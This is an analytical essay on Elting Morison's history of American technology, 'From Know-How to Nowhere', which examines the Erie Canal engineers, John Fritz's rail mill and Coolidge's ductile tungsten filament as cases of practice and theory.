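# Elting E. Morison's "From Know-How to Nowhere" (1974)

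## The book, its author and its question

*From Know-How to Nowhere: The Development of American Technology* is a short history of American engineering by Elting E. Morison (1909–1995), a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Basic Books published it on November 29, 1974, according to Kirkus Reviews. Morison starts with the canal builders of the early republic, who learned their trade on the job, and ends with the large technical systems of his own time. He wrote the history to raise the question of what technology was for in the present, because he thought Americans had learned to make almost anything but had never decided what purpose it should serve.

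Morison phrased the question as "how to organize a technological world we can live in." Leo Marx, a historian of American culture who worked with him at MIT, quoted the phrase at a memorial colloquium in December 1995, and Marx, Moses and Hughes (1996) published their talks from that day in *Elting E. Morison*. The word "organize" implies that the machinery already exists and that the trouble lies in how people have put it together. "Live in" implies that technology is a set of surroundings, much larger than a tool a person picks up and puts down.

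Know-how is practical skill in making things work. A builder can have plenty of it without knowing why his structure stands up or ever asking whether anyone needs it. The "nowhere" of the title refers to the failure to ask that second question. Morison calls building by experience "rule of thumb", which is also the heading of the book's first half. The builder tries something, sees where it fails and corrects it, without much theory.

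In *Technology and the Human Dimension*, a 1985 interview with Invention & Technology, Morison defined technology broadly as "the entire system of things and forces that we have put together," including science, invention and engineering. He added that this system had displaced much of the natural environment. He used the steam engine to show how the parts of the system affect one another. Mechanics built it with no theory to guide them, physicists developed thermodynamics while trying to understand how it worked, and engineers then used thermodynamics to build better engines. Morison gave this definition eleven years after the book, though he had been writing about a man-made environment since the 1960s.

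### A naval historian among engineers

Morison came to the study of machinery through naval and political history. His first book, *Admiral Sims and the Modern American Navy* (1942), was a biography of an officer who had forced the navy to adopt a new method of gunnery. MIT hired him in 1946 as an assistant professor of English, according to MIT News' *Professor Elting E. Morison dies at 85*. He later edited eight volumes of Theodore Roosevelt's letters and wrote a biography of Henry L. Stimson, who had served as secretary of state and secretary of war. Goodbody's *Morison, Elting Elmore* records that in 1953 he became professor of industrial history in MIT's Sloan School of Management, where he directed a program on technological change.

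MIT did much to turn Morison toward technology. He told Invention & Technology that nobody could live there without noticing how much its work influenced American society. When he arrived, the engineers were losing power within the institute to the scientists, above all the physicists, and he admired the good temper with which they resisted. Joel Moses, MIT's provost in 1995, explained in his contribution to Marx and colleagues that engineering schools had done little research before the Second World War and had relied on generous safety margins in design. At MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, physicists and mathematicians learned the new technology faster than the engineers did, and after the war the schools rebuilt their courses around mathematics and science. Morison had therefore watched practical men give way to theorists at MIT well before he wrote a history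 centered on that change.

Much of his work at MIT was getting people from different fields to work together. Moses names him as a principal author of the Lewis Commission report of 1949, which recommended that MIT create a School of Humanities and Social Science. In 1950 he took a leading part in Project Troy, a State Department-funded summer study in which physicists, economists, psychologists and an anthropologist looked for ways to reach Soviet citizens through Voice of America broadcasts. In the same memorial, the historian Thomas Hughes quotes Morison's judgment that Troy had not changed the course of history, or even State Department policy, but had offered its members "the best possible liberal education" for their own times. In 1985 Morison was still advising young engineers to find a peer in history or philosophy and tackle one real difficulty together.

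Morison left MIT for Yale in 1966 and returned in 1972. Jerome Wiesner, MIT's new president, and Walter Rosenblith, the provost, wanted to train engineers and scientists who also understood the society around them, and they put Morison in charge of the planning. The project, which he half-jokingly called "the New Jerusalem," became MIT's Program in Science, Technology, and Society. *From Know-How to Nowhere* appeared two years into that work.

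### Means and ends

Leo Marx read Morison's whole career as an argument about means and ends. He traced it to the Calvinism of old New England, which saw practical callings as the indispensable means to a good life but ranked spiritual ends above them. Morison's forebears included a clergyman and a celebrated bridge engineer. In Marx's view, Morison kept both parts of this inheritance in secular form, holding that technical power was vitally important but must never rank highest among a society's values. Marx thought that by 1974 Morison saw a gap between means and ends that often looked too wide to bridge.

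The ancestry is the weaker part of this reading. Marx was speaking as a friend at a memorial, and a minister in the family explains very little by itself. Morison's ranking of ends above means is better supported, because he stated it himself. "For me, the reference point is man," he told Invention & Technology. He thought people should decide what sort of life they want to lead and then design the structure to support it. His example of the wrong order was to ask what machine could reach the moon, build it, and then work out why anyone should colonize the moon.

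Morison asked for a world that people could live in, which Marx described as a more modest goal than his own, a more humane and more just form of life. Morison's goal is also easier to check, because a factory that exhausts its workers fails to meet it under almost any theory of justice.

### Gunfire at sea and the artificial environment

Morison had already written about the human side of machinery in *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* (1966). In its best-known chapter, he describes how the United States Navy resisted a better way of aiming its guns. Morison (1950) had first published the case in a magazine as "A Case Study of Innovation."

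Before 1898 the gun pointer, the sailor who aimed and fired, estimated the range, turned a small wheel to set the barrel at the right height, and waited for the ship's roll to carry his sights across the target. He had to start pressing the button slightly early to allow for the lag between the impulse to fire and the act. In 1898 Percy Scott, captain of the British ship *Scylla*, watched his crews shoot badly in rough weather and noticed that one pointer did better than the others. Without realizing it, the man was working his wheel back and forth to offset part of the roll. Scott changed the gearing so that any pointer could easily do the same. He also remounted the telescopic sights so that they no longer recoiled with the gun into the pointer's eye, and rigged a small moving target for daily practice. The result was continuous-aim firing, which used a new combination of existing gun,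 gear and telescope.

The improvement was large. In 1899 five American ships fired at an old lightship for five minutes each, at 1,600 yards, and hit its sails twice. Six years later one gunner scored fifteen hits in a minute at the same range, on a target 75 feet by 25, and half of them struck a bull's-eye 50 inches square. Morison's comparison exaggerates the new method's effect because it sets a squadron's ordinary practice against one man's very good minute, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

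William S. Sims, an American lieutenant, learned continuous-aim firing from Scott on the China Station in 1900 and sent thirteen reports on it to Washington. At first the Navy's bureaus did not answer. When Sims used sharper language and circulated copies among other officers, the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance replied that the method was impossible, because tests had shown that five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But the bureau had run those tests on solid ground, where the gun's inertia does not help the gunner, and ships were already using the method at sea. Officials then called Sims an egotist and a falsifier of evidence. He wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, an extraordinary step for a lieutenant, and Roosevelt brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice.

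Morison argued that officers resisted because a navy is a society built around its weapons, not because they were stupid. Daily routine, rank and loyalty all depend on those weapons, and officers sense "quite correctly" that a new one will rearrange their lives. They were right, since gunnery officers soon gained standing and promotion that they had never had before. Morison did not make a simple hero of Sims, who was his father-in-law and the subject of his first book. Sims wanted "scalps," and his manner made it hard for self-respecting opponents to give way. In Morison's account, each party had become attached to a part of the whole: its own equipment, an inherited way of life, or rebellion for its own sake. He tentatively proposed that any group define its "grand object" and make sure that every member knew it.

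That remedy works only where somebody can say what the goal is. The Navy could, because it existed to fight, and nobody in the quarrel over gunnery denied that a gun should hit its target. The difficulty was getting people to accept a better way to reach a goal they already shared.

The 1966 book also describes a different problem. Hughes, in Marx and colleagues, quotes a passage from its eighth chapter in which Morison suggests that the whole technical system may have become too large, intricate and quick to change for people to live in comfortably. The machinery they had developed to control a resistant natural world might itself have become "an artificial environment of such complication that we cannot control it." Three years later he was blunter. He told a commission on education at MIT that people were no longer in the position of Job before an almighty God. They now had that power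 themselves, and "we have to manage the plant."

A whole society has no outside authority like Roosevelt to settle the matter, and no bureau has a mission statement for it. In the gunnery case, Morison had been able to leave aside the question of what the machinery was for, but it became the subject of his next book on technology.

### The plan of the 1974 book

*From Know-How to Nowhere* (Morison, 1974) has nine chapters in two parts. The five chapters of Part I, "The Rule of Thumb," begin with introductory remarks, then cover building in early America, the canal and railroad engineer John B. Jervis, John Fritz and his iron rail mill, and the state of the art in 1860. The four chapters of Part II, "Ideas Come to Power," begin with the stock of scientific knowledge that engineers draw on, move to the research behind the tungsten lamp filament and then to a "parable" about ships at sea, and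 close with "Some Notes on Visions."

The two longest chapters, on the filament and Jervis, run just over thirty pages each, while the bibliographical notes fill two pages. These proportions reflect Morison's method. He told Invention & Technology that he liked "the small case, the clean structure," in which he could isolate how people respond to a machine or a procedure, and he had already used such a case effectively in his gunnery study. A few well-chosen cases can show a change in working habits very clearly, but they cannot establish how common the change was, and two pages of notes leave a skeptical reader little to check.

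Before all this, Morison placed a quotation from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Morison's brother Robert S. Morison, who also taught at MIT, gives the core of it in *Visions*. Whitehead gives philosophers, students and practical men the task "to recreate and reenact a vision of the world," and warns that if they fail to coordinate their impulses and thoughts by reason, civilization will sink for centuries into "a mere welter of minor excitements." He called for this vision as part of an argument about foresight. Earlier thinkers had assumed that children would live in much the same conditions as their parents, but conditions now changed within a single lifetime. People could no longer rely on inherited routine to decide what to do, and they needed a shared understanding of what was worth doing.

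A vision in this sense is a shared idea of the life that technology should serve, rather than a forecast of new devices. Robert Morison connected the quotation with the closing "Notes on Visions," where his brother reviews past visions and the chances of finding another. He concluded that people cannot judge a technology by its immediate costs and benefits alone and must ask where it fits in some larger picture of the future. He remarked that engineers were very good at getting a traveler to Paris in three hours but very poor at telling him what to do on arrival. Elting Morison came to find the word "vision" "too strong" because he doubted that people could comprehend the kind of world they wanted for the whole human race.

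Morison argues across his cases that early American builders had little theory but worked on definite jobs for obvious needs, such as moving goods across country or making rails for a railroad. Their ignorance limited what they could attempt, and their purposes guided the work. In the later nineteenth century engineers began to apply general ideas from science, and companies then learned to produce such ideas deliberately in laboratories. This removed the old limits. Engineers could now do far more than any particular need required, and "progress" replaced particular purposes. Kirkus Reviews picked out Morison's word for the result, a "mismatch" between the power people had acquired and their confusion about what they needed. He wanted people to build "a technological firmament that will really fit us," and to find out by experiment what would fit.

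Morison's argument depends on a contrast between two periods, and he has to be right about both. If the canal builders and ironmasters were also unsure what their works were for, or if the men in the later laboratories had purposes as definite as a canal company's, the growth of theory did not cause the confusion he complained of in 1974.

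## Canal builders and an ironmaster: engineering by trial before 1860

### The Middlesex Canal

A canal is a series of level stretches of water joined by locks, so its planners must know the height of the ground along the whole route before anyone digs. The proprietors of the Middlesex Canal, a 27-mile waterway between the Merrimack River and Boston harbor, hired Samuel Thompson of nearby Woburn to make the first survey. In 1884 The Bay State Monthly compared his results with the correct figures. Thompson had measured a climb of 68½ feet from Medford to the Concord River, but the real climb was 104 feet. He also recorded a further rise of 16½ feet from the Concord to the Merrimack, which was actually almost 25 feet lower than the Concord. This second error was more dangerous because a canal takes in water at its highest point and lets it run down to both ends. The highest point was at the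 Concord, but Thompson's survey placed it at the Merrimack.

In the spring of 1794 the proprietors sent Loammi Baldwin, who was to supervise construction, to look at canals farther south. In Pennsylvania he met the English engineer William Weston and persuaded him to come and survey the Middlesex. Gerber (2021), in *More On the Middlesex Canal*, partly credits Weston's wife, who wanted to mix in Boston society. Weston had the right levels by August. Morison's verdict on him, quoted in Invention & Technology's *Engineering The Erie Canal*, is that "Knowing not much, he knew a great deal more than anyone else."

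The magazine is harsher than Morison, claiming that many of the structures Weston designed for the Middlesex fell apart. But New York's canal commissioners, who inspected the canal in 1816, reported that Weston's levels had proved correct and that the company had then built the canal without further help from any European engineer. The American Canal Society's *The Middlesex Canal and It’s Roll in the Development of the Erie* reprints their account. If the commissioners were right, Baldwin and his contractors were responsible for most of the failures.

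A visitor could see and record many failures. Workmen had left logs and stumps in the banks, which had rotted and let the water out. Where two contractors' stretches of embankment met, stones had rolled down from both and formed a leaky seam. Carpenters had joined the timber aqueducts with tenons, which soon rot, when they could have used knees and bolts as shipbuilders do. At one marsh, laborers kept tipping in earth until the embankment had sunk 60 feet, although someone could have measured the soft ground first by pushing an iron rod into it. The next builder could avoid all of these mistakes without any theory.

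### The Erie Canal, 1817–1825

The Erie Canal was much bigger, running 363 miles between Albany and Buffalo. It was 40 feet wide at the surface and 4 feet deep, with 83 locks and 18 aqueducts. Work started on July 4, 1817, and the canal opened on October 26, 1825. Whitford, in *History of the Canal System of the State of New York*, puts the cost at a little more than seven million dollars, and *Invention & Technology* puts it at about $7.9 million. Tolls repaid the cost in less than ten years.

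The commissioners first offered Weston $7,000 a year to come back from England and take charge. He declined, citing his age, and they turned to local men. Benjamin Wright and James Geddes were judges who had learned surveying because it helped them settle disputes over deeds. Opponents in the state assembly asked what canals the two had built.

The Erie's engineers had very little experience, but some later writers have exaggerated how little. According to Invention & Technology, none of the principal engineers had ever seen a canal or taken a level. Whitford wrote that the continent offered no model to guide them, yet he also mentions that Wright had learned to use a leveling instrument while working for an earlier navigation company. Two of the engineers also went with the commissioners to examine the Middlesex Canal, which had three-quarters of the width and depth New York chose for the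 Erie.

Critics attacked the leveling above all. They said that an ordinary spirit level could not carry a line over such distances without errors as great as the whole depth of the canal. In 1818 Geddes tested this by running a second line of levels between Rome and Syracuse, around Oneida Lake, which formed a circuit of nearly a hundred miles with the existing line. If both lines were accurate, they would give the same height for the ground where they met. They differed by less than an inch and a half. Workers later let the water into a sixty-mile stretch that Canvass White, Wright's assistant, had leveled, and found his leveling entirely correct.

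The engineers also took the work in a sensible order, beginning with the middle section, 94 fairly easy miles between Utica and the Seneca River. They finished it in the fall of 1819. East of Utica the canal had to drop 419 feet in 109 miles, much of it along the cramped banks of the Mohawk. The commissioners later admitted that if they had started there, the whole attempt would probably have failed. Even with that practice, the builders did not fully trust their work. After they finished the great embankment over Irondequoit Creek in October 1822, they drained the embankment every night until the season closed.

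### Waterproof cement

The engineers still had no affordable mortar that would hold under water. American builders had made their first locks of wood, which rotted quickly, and then of brick, which lasted about six years, probably because they had laid it in common lime mortar. Hydraulic cement hardens under water, but the only known supplies were in Europe, and importing enough would have been ruinously expensive. Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *The Erie Canal* says the engineers compromised and planned to build stone locks with lime mortar, using imported cement only along the outer edges of the joints. Such locks would have lasted for a while.

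White had gone to England at his own expense the previous winter. He walked more than 2,000 miles to inspect canals, and saw how the English made and used hydraulic cement. In 1818 contractors on the Erie found that some local quicklime would not slake, meaning that it did not break down properly when they added water. Andrew Bartow, a physician, thought he knew a use for the rock. In a tavern at Chittenango he mixed the powdered rock with sand and left a ball of it in a bucket of water overnight, and by morning it was hard enough to roll across the floor. White heated and ground limestones from several places until he had a reliable cement. Builders used more than 400,000 bushels of it before the canal was finished.

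The *Transactions of the American Philosophical Society* published an *Analysis of the Hydraulic Lime Used in Constructing the Erie Canal* in 1825, years after the cement was first used in the locks. This is a fair example of practice preceding chemistry, but a weaker one of Americans making discoveries on their own, since White knew what to look for from having seen it in England. Gerber, whom the American Canal Society quotes, suspects that the New Yorkers also used Baldwin's research on cement from the Middlesex, though he has no document to prove it. White gained little from his work because manufacturers ignored his patent and a proposal in the legislature to pay him $10,000 failed.

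### John B. Jervis

Jervis left school at fifteen and spent seven years on his father's farm. In 1817 he took a job as an axeman, clearing trees for Wright's surveyors. In a passage that *Erie Canal* (2016) reprints, he recalled that the use of the level was "all dark to me." He read two books on it over the winter. The next year he carried the target on which the surveyor takes his sights, and he eventually taught the head of his party, a minister named David Bates, how to measure elevations. According to the engineers' society ASCE, he became resident engineer of about seven miles of the canal two years later, at $1.25 a day, and by 1824 he had charge of more than fifty.

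Jervis learned about failure by looking after a working canal. Years later he told other engineers that the work was new and often broke down, and that he and his men repaired each weak point as it appeared. He also learned to take a good design from anybody. Surveying was well understood by then, but the engineers knew little about structures and talked them over with local mechanics. A carpenter named Cady drew the plan for the wooden trough that carried the canal across streams, and the engineers used it for nearly all their timber aqueducts.

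In 1825 Jervis followed Wright to the Delaware and Hudson Canal as his principal assistant, and he later became its chief engineer. He was also chief engineer of two New York railroads. His best-known work is the Croton Aqueduct, which carried water about forty miles to New York City. The water commissioners had fired their first chief engineer, Major David Bates Douglass, who had taught engineering at West Point. According to the Croton Historical Archive, they chose Jervis to replace him largely for his experience with artificial waterways. Jervis started in 1837 with the dam on the Croton River (Rappole, *Old Croton Aqueduct*). The aqueduct served the city from 1842 until 1893.

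Jervis also went back to the Erie, which the state began to enlarge in 1836, and there he could correct the mistakes of his youth. Above Albany the first builders had crowded about seventeen locks into two miles, and he spread them over three and a half. At Schoharie Creek boats had crossed through a pool behind a dam, which caused trouble at high water, and the new plan carried them over on an aqueduct. Whitford reports that this last change was said to restore the levels that another engineer, Charles Brodhead, had proposed before the digging began. The state needed more than ten years and a much larger budget to act on his proposal. The engineers also wanted to do away with two long aqueducts over the Mohawk, but the canal board refused.

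### John Fritz and the third roll

Fritz arrived in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in June 1854 to run the Cambria Iron Company's unfinished rail mill. To make a rail, ironworkers heated a "pile," or stack of iron bars, until the bars would weld together, then squeezed it through a series of grooves in a pair of heavy rolls. Each groove brought the iron closer to the shape of a rail. The rolls turned in only one direction, so after every pass the men had to send the iron back over the top before feeding it into the next groove, and it cooled on the way. A metallurgy textbook, in its chapter on *The Five Leading Types of Mill*, calls this the "pull-over" mill and notes that it did no work on the iron during the return.

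Cambria's iron was poor and held up badly under this treatment. *John Fritz Autobiography* describes how the first pile split in two and went to the scrap yard. Fritz lowered the heat, recut the rolls and persuaded the owners to buy better iron for the parts of the rail that tore. His men found that when a pile split partway, they could turn it end for end and the next pass would close it up. But turning took time, and many piles grew too cold to roll. The men built a heavy buggy and used it as a battering ram to force split piles into the rolls.

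Fritz wanted to put a third roll above the other two. In a three-high mill, the middle roll turns against both of its neighbors, so the mill shapes the iron as it goes out between the lower pair and again as it comes back between the upper pair. The iron comes back with its other end in front, so nobody has to turn it around.

Almost everyone opposed Fritz's three-high rail mill. The company had already failed twice in two years, and Fritz had helped to raise new capital in Philadelphia without mentioning his plan, because he was sure that revealing the full cost would defeat the whole scheme. When he proposed the mill, the directors ordered him to build an improved two-high mill instead. He refused and they gave way, but a minority of the partners then served legal notice that they would hold the managers personally responsible for the result. Leading ironmakers called the mill a wild experiment.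 The heaters and rollers, the skilled men who would have to work it, sent a committee to say that it would never run and that they would suffer by it. Edward Townsend, the vice president, came to the works one Sunday, talked it through with Fritz on a pile of discarded rails, and told him to "go ahead and build the mill as you want it." Townsend backed Fritz roughly as Roosevelt later backed Sims, but he had less evidence to go on, because a British ship was already using the gunnery method Sims promoted, while the three-high rail mill had no such precedent.

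Fritz then alarmed his remaining friends by leaving out the breaking pieces, weak parts that other builders put in so that they would snap before a roll did. He preferred a "grand old smash-up once in a while" to constant small stoppages. He shut the old mill down on July 3, 1857, and had the new one ready on July 29. Because all the heaters opposed it, he kept them away and let a furnace smoke for several days as a decoy. The first three piles went through smoothly and came out as perfect rails. Then part of the new engine overheated unnoticed, because everybody had been watching the rolls, and bent a rod. The heaters walked in, saw three unrolled piles on the floor and thought the mill had failed until the superintendent sent them to look at the rails at the other end.

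Three rails are enough to show that a machine can work, but not that it will be profitable. Fritz was also telling the story some fifty years later, after he had turned out to be right. Warren (2008), in *Establishment and Growth*, supports him on the main point, that the three-high mill raised efficiency and reduced costs. Warren also confirms that Fritz got on badly with the directors. In 1860 Fritz left for a rival company at Bethlehem.

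### Purposes and theory

In Morison's account, builders like these had obvious needs to serve and made errors they could see and correct. He thought their lack of interest in theory was reasonable. In 1985 an interviewer for Invention & Technology reminded him of Tocqueville's complaint that Americans lacked the pure desire to know. Morison answered that they were settling a huge country and "had to use every practical means at our disposal," with no time to sit and think about philosophical implications.

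The cases fit Morison's account of errors well, since a leaking bank or a split pile is hard to miss. They also fit his account of purposes, at least for the men in charge, because Jervis's canals had to carry boats and Fritz's mill had to make rails that did not crack.

Engineering theory was more advanced by 1860 than the phrase "rule of thumb" implies. Squire Whipple, an instrument maker who built iron bridges over the Erie Canal, published a book in 1847 that later engineers credited with working out the scientific basis of American bridge building. Whitford, who tells Whipple's story, also quotes him as still insisting in 1873 that practical test was generally "the only satisfactory means" of judging a mechanical device. Whipple evidently saw no conflict between calculating a bridge and trying it out. The change that Morison places after 1860 therefore began earlier and more gradually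 than his two-part design allows.

### The men who dug

Morison uses "human scale" to mean machinery that people can understand, manage and live with. Anyone could understand a canal with a horse walking beside it, but it was harder for the men who dug it to live with.

The commissioners divided the Erie Canal into contracts of about three miles each, many of which went to men who lived along the route. According to DPLA's *Canal Labor*, two to three thousand men worked on the middle section in 1818–19. Mechanics there invented machines for clearing the forest, including a wheeled stump-puller that let seven men and two horses pull thirty or forty stumps a day. Digging methods changed little. Hanna's *Erins on the Erie* (2002), which relies on the historians Peter Way, Carol Sheriff and Ronald Shaw, describes men working up to fifteen hours a day in summer with shovels, picks and wheelbarrows,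 for $8 to $12 a month. Most of the early workers were American-born. The share of Irish immigrants grew after 1819, and in 1821 Governor DeWitt Clinton pardoned Irish prisoners on condition that they finish their sentences working on the canal.

The canal commissioners praised the engineers for several days of exertion in the marshes near Cayuga Lake, in water "from six inches to a foot in depth." The laborers dug in the same depth of water, with leeches on their swollen legs and mosquitoes around them. More than a thousand men fell ill in 1819, the historian Erik Loomis writes in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2013). Few died, but most could not work for a long time.

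Loomis puts the canal's total dead at over a thousand. Hanna notes that the state kept no records of its laborers, which makes the figure hard to check. Gunpowder killed men who had little training in its use, and others died when banks collapsed on them or when they fell from locks and aqueducts. Contractors held that a laborer accepted these risks when he took the job, and that they therefore owed him nothing for an injury.

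Mark Ferrara's *The Raging Erie* (2024) tries to tell the canal's history from this side. In a review, Stanger (2025) summarizes its argument as a contradiction: the canal brought more democracy by letting people move and meet, but also more inequality and callous treatment of the workers it depended on. Ferrara writes about child laborers, women, Black Americans seeking freedom and the animals on the towpath as well as the Irish. The book adds little new evidence. It rests mainly on secondary sources, according to Stanger, and a well-read canal enthusiast will learn nothing from it except in the chapter on the Iroquois, according to the American Canal Society's *Book Review* (2024). The older research by Way and Sheriff provides stronger support for claims about the laborers.

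Way argues in *Common Labour* that canal workers were powerless because they had no skills to bargain with. This bears on Morison's book, which is about skill. Jervis could rise from axeman to chief engineer because his first job put him in a surveying party, near the instruments and people he could question. Laborers digging in the marsh had no such chance. The Erie taught engineering to only a small share of its workers, though many historians have called it a school of engineering.

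It also matters who bore the losses from a mistake. The builders repaired leaks quickly because a dry canal earned no tolls. They moved the marsh excavation to the winter, when the ground froze and the mosquitoes were gone, but only after they had lost labor to sickness. One contractor complained bitterly that an epidemic had forced him to raise wages from $12 a month to as much as $17. Other losses never appeared in their accounts. Bunk's *363 Miles That Transformed America* counts many New England farms among the casualties of the trade the canal opened up, and Ferrara begins with the Iroquois, who lost their land to make way for the canal.

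## The research laboratory and the ships at sea: when theory took over

Morison opens the second half of his book with a chapter called "Plumbing the Reservoirs of Knowledge." A reservoir of knowledge is the stock of general scientific ideas that engineers draw on. The image goes back to a fear that engineers would use up the ideas scholars had collected. Morison told Invention & Technology that from about 1870, people writing in British learned societies and journals expressed this fear and asked how to refill the supply.

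The image is slightly misleading, because applying an idea doesn't use it up, though the supply of ideas that nobody has yet applied can run short. Machinery can also lead to new ideas, as the steam engine did when it led physicists to thermodynamics.

In Morison's account, the Germans replenished the stock of knowledge most systematically, above all in chemistry. They organized research and studied how to connect its results with manufacturing. He cited one large chemical company that employed 148 "scientific chemists" around the 1890s and left them free to be original. He did not say how many did original research and how many tested the day's output.

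Americans gave the question little thought until they began to use electricity, which Morison believed they could not use effectively without a good deal of theory. A mechanic can watch a piston move and hear a joint leak, but he can detect a current in a wire only when something turns, heats up or burns. Morison's contrast between steam and electricity holds better for generators and networks, which engineers had to design by calculation, than for the lamp, whose early filaments Edison made from cotton thread, then cardboard, then bamboo.

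Other industries managed without research for much longer. From 1880 until recent times, Morison said, American steel companies met rising demand by lighting another furnace and saw no need for original work in metallurgy. Bill Jones, one of Andrew Carnegie's best engineers, thought that "these damned chemists" might ruin the business. Morison also knew of a casting company that had about a thousand workers and used a process dating from ancient Egypt. Nobody had done research on the process until very recently, but by 1985 the firm depended on a technical center of about twenty people. He called the change a "gradual infiltration," which describes it better than his book's sharp division into two parts.

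### The laboratory at Schenectady

General Electric hired Willis Whitney, an MIT chemist, in 1900 as the first director of its research laboratory in Schenectady, New York. Morison considered it the first serious industrial laboratory in America to do very basic research, and thought its work was well ahead of most universities'.

That is generous to the laboratory's first years. In 1905 it had about thirty employees in an old factory building, according to *William David Coolidge* (Suits, 1982), a memoir by Coolidge's successor as director. Whitney held weekly research meetings to create an academic atmosphere, but he had trouble persuading university scientists to join him. His main success so far was the GEM lamp, a version of GE's existing lamp with an improved carbon filament. It alone more than repaid what the company had spent on the laboratory.

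William Coolidge, a former student of Whitney's, arrived from MIT that September. He had trained as an electrical engineer and then taken a doctorate in physics at Leipzig. According to *Tungsten's Brilliant, Hidden History* (American Scientist, 2020), he came because he was in debt. He doubted that a company working for its stockholders would let him choose interesting problems, and he feared he would end up doing menial work in a corner of the plant.

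### Why carbon had to go

An incandescent lamp works by heating a thin thread with an electric current until it glows. Most of the energy escapes as heat, but the share that becomes visible light rises as the thread gets hotter. A carbon thread evaporates at these temperatures without melting, which thins the thread and blackens the glass, so lamp makers had to run it fairly cool. Edison's first commercial lamp gave 3 lumens of light per watt of power, according to the Franklin Institute's *Case Files*.

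Energy cost much more in Europe, where inventors had begun to replace carbon filaments with metal ones. Osmium filaments were brighter and more efficient, but the metal was so rare that customers had to return their burned-out bulbs. Tantalum lamps lasted more than 900 hours on direct current but lost 70 percent of that life on alternating current, which most American networks supplied.

Tungsten seemed the best filament material in theory, because it melts at 3,422°C, higher than any other metal, and evaporates very little even when white-hot. But it was also extremely hard and brittle. In Vienna, the inventors Just and Hanaman mixed tungsten powder with a binder, squirted the paste into threads and sintered them (heated the grains until they joined without melting). The threads gave excellent light but broke easily. GE bought rights to the method, and Whitney used it to make filaments himself.

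### How Coolidge made tungsten ductile

A ductile metal can be stretched into wire without breaking. Whitney gave his scientists different elements to examine, and Coolidge started with tantalum, briefly tried molybdenum and then settled on tungsten. He pressed the powder into a rod, sintered it and tried to force it through a hole, but failed. Filing the metal damaged the file. He then squirted tungsten in a starch binder, but the scorched binder blackened the bulb.

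In March 1906 a spongy tungsten rod fell into a pool of mercury, which soaked into its pores. Coolidge remembered a dentist from his childhood mixing silver shavings with mercury to make a soft paste for a filling. He mixed tungsten with mercury, bismuth and cadmium, squirted the mixture out as a thread and drove off the softer metals with heat. GE sold nearly half a million of the resulting lamps, but the filaments were still too brittle to survive the shaking of a car or train.

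Coolidge and four technicians therefore returned to solid rods. They hammered them at various temperatures, hired a blacksmith to improve the hammering, ran them through a hot rolling mill and squeezed them between hot blocks. American Scientist counts the rolling mill among the failures. Suits calls it the first real clue, because filaments that had passed between heated rolls were somewhat less brittle. Both can be right, since a less brittle filament may still break too easily to sell. Finally, they pulled hot tungsten through tapered holes in a series of hard blocks, called dies, each hole smaller than the last, and got a thread that bent at room temperature.

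The laboratory method was far too slow for a factory. In December 1908 Coolidge visited a wire and needle manufacturer in Ansonia, Connecticut, whose swaging machines thinned copper wire by striking it thousands of times a minute. Whitney persuaded GE to pay for a swaging machine and diamond dies, which arrived by the spring of 1909. IEEE's *William D. Coolidge and Ductile Tungsten* (1995) recounts that Coolidge reported the new metal to the American Institute of Electrical Engineers in May 1910. Lamps with the drawn wire were on sale by 1911 at the latest. The work had taken about five years.

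Coolidge describes the finished process in *Tungsten and method of making the same for use as filaments*, the patent GE received in 1913. Workers purified tungsten oxide, fired it in a clay crucible and heated it in hydrogen for six to fifteen hours to remove the oxygen. They pressed the metal powder into six-inch sticks, baked them, and sintered each one for about fifteen minutes with a current of 1,700 to 1,800 amperes. An operator then thrust the white-hot stick into the swaging machine, pulled it out at once, reheated it, gripped it by the other end and put it through again. After about twenty passes through smaller and smaller dies, the stick had become a wire about three hundredths of an inch thick. Workers then drew the wire, red-hot at first, through dozens of dies until it was half a thousandth of an inch thick.

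Coolidge had to control the temperature closely. Above about 1,500°C the metal was soft enough to shape, but hammering did not improve it, and it could lose any improvement it already had. At about 1,200°C or below, repeated working stretched its crystals into fibers. After enough of this working, the wire stayed flexible when it cooled, and the best samples were at least as strong as the best steel.

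### What the lamp gained

The size of the improvement depends on which lamps are compared. Irving Langmuir, who joined the laboratory in 1909 with a doctoral thesis on heat transfer in hot gases, found that filling Coolidge's bulb with an inert gas doubled its light. Suits puts the gas-filled lamp at about ten times the efficiency of Edison's and the GEM lamp at three times. The doubling implies that the drawn filament in a vacuum was about five times as efficient as Edison's lamp. By these ratios it gave the same light as a GEM lamp for two-fifths less power, close to the one-third saving over "conventional filaments" that another Invention & Technology article reports.

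But ten times the Franklin Institute's 3 lumens per watt would be 30, nearly double what an ordinary 100-watt tungsten bulb gave at the end of the twentieth century. Suits must have started from a dimmer Edison lamp or rounded up. Sales are better evidence of tungsten's advantage. American Scientist reports that by 1916, 85 percent of the incandescent bulbs sold in the United States had tungsten filaments.

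### Theory and trial in the filament

Morison called his chapter on this work "Tying Practice to Theory," and the laboratory did use theory to decide where to look. Elements close together in the periodic table often share properties, so Whitney chose his candidates from osmium's neighbors, which reduced the search to a few metals.

Theory helped much less with making the wire, and some of the published science was misleading. In the patent, Coolidge quoted a standard 1907 chemistry treatise that described the purest tungsten then available as not ductile, either cold or hot. He found that this was wrong by heating and hammering the metal.

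Coolidge also improved the metal without fully knowing why. Tungsten oxide fired in clay crucibles from Battersea, in London, made better filaments. He had the oxide analyzed, found that it had picked up alumina and silica, and aimed for 0.8 to 1.5 percent of them. If a batch had too little, workers fired it again in a new crucible. American Scientist attributes the benefit to potassium, which also came from the clay. If that is correct, Coolidge was measuring the wrong ingredients, and his method worked because the oxide picked up potassium along with them.

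Coolidge wrote in the patent that the invention did not depend "upon any theory of operation," then gave his opinion that trapped gases spoiled rods made from fine powder. Inventors have a legal reason to include such a disclaimer, since a mistaken explanation might endanger their claim, but it also describes the work accurately. Coolidge relied on trial and error as much as Fritz had, though with purer materials, better instruments and a company that could pay for five years of failures.

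Langmuir's gas-filled bulb fits Morison's chapter title better. He arrived with general knowledge of how hot gases carry heat, saw that a glowing filament posed the same problem, and set up experiments that improved the lamp.

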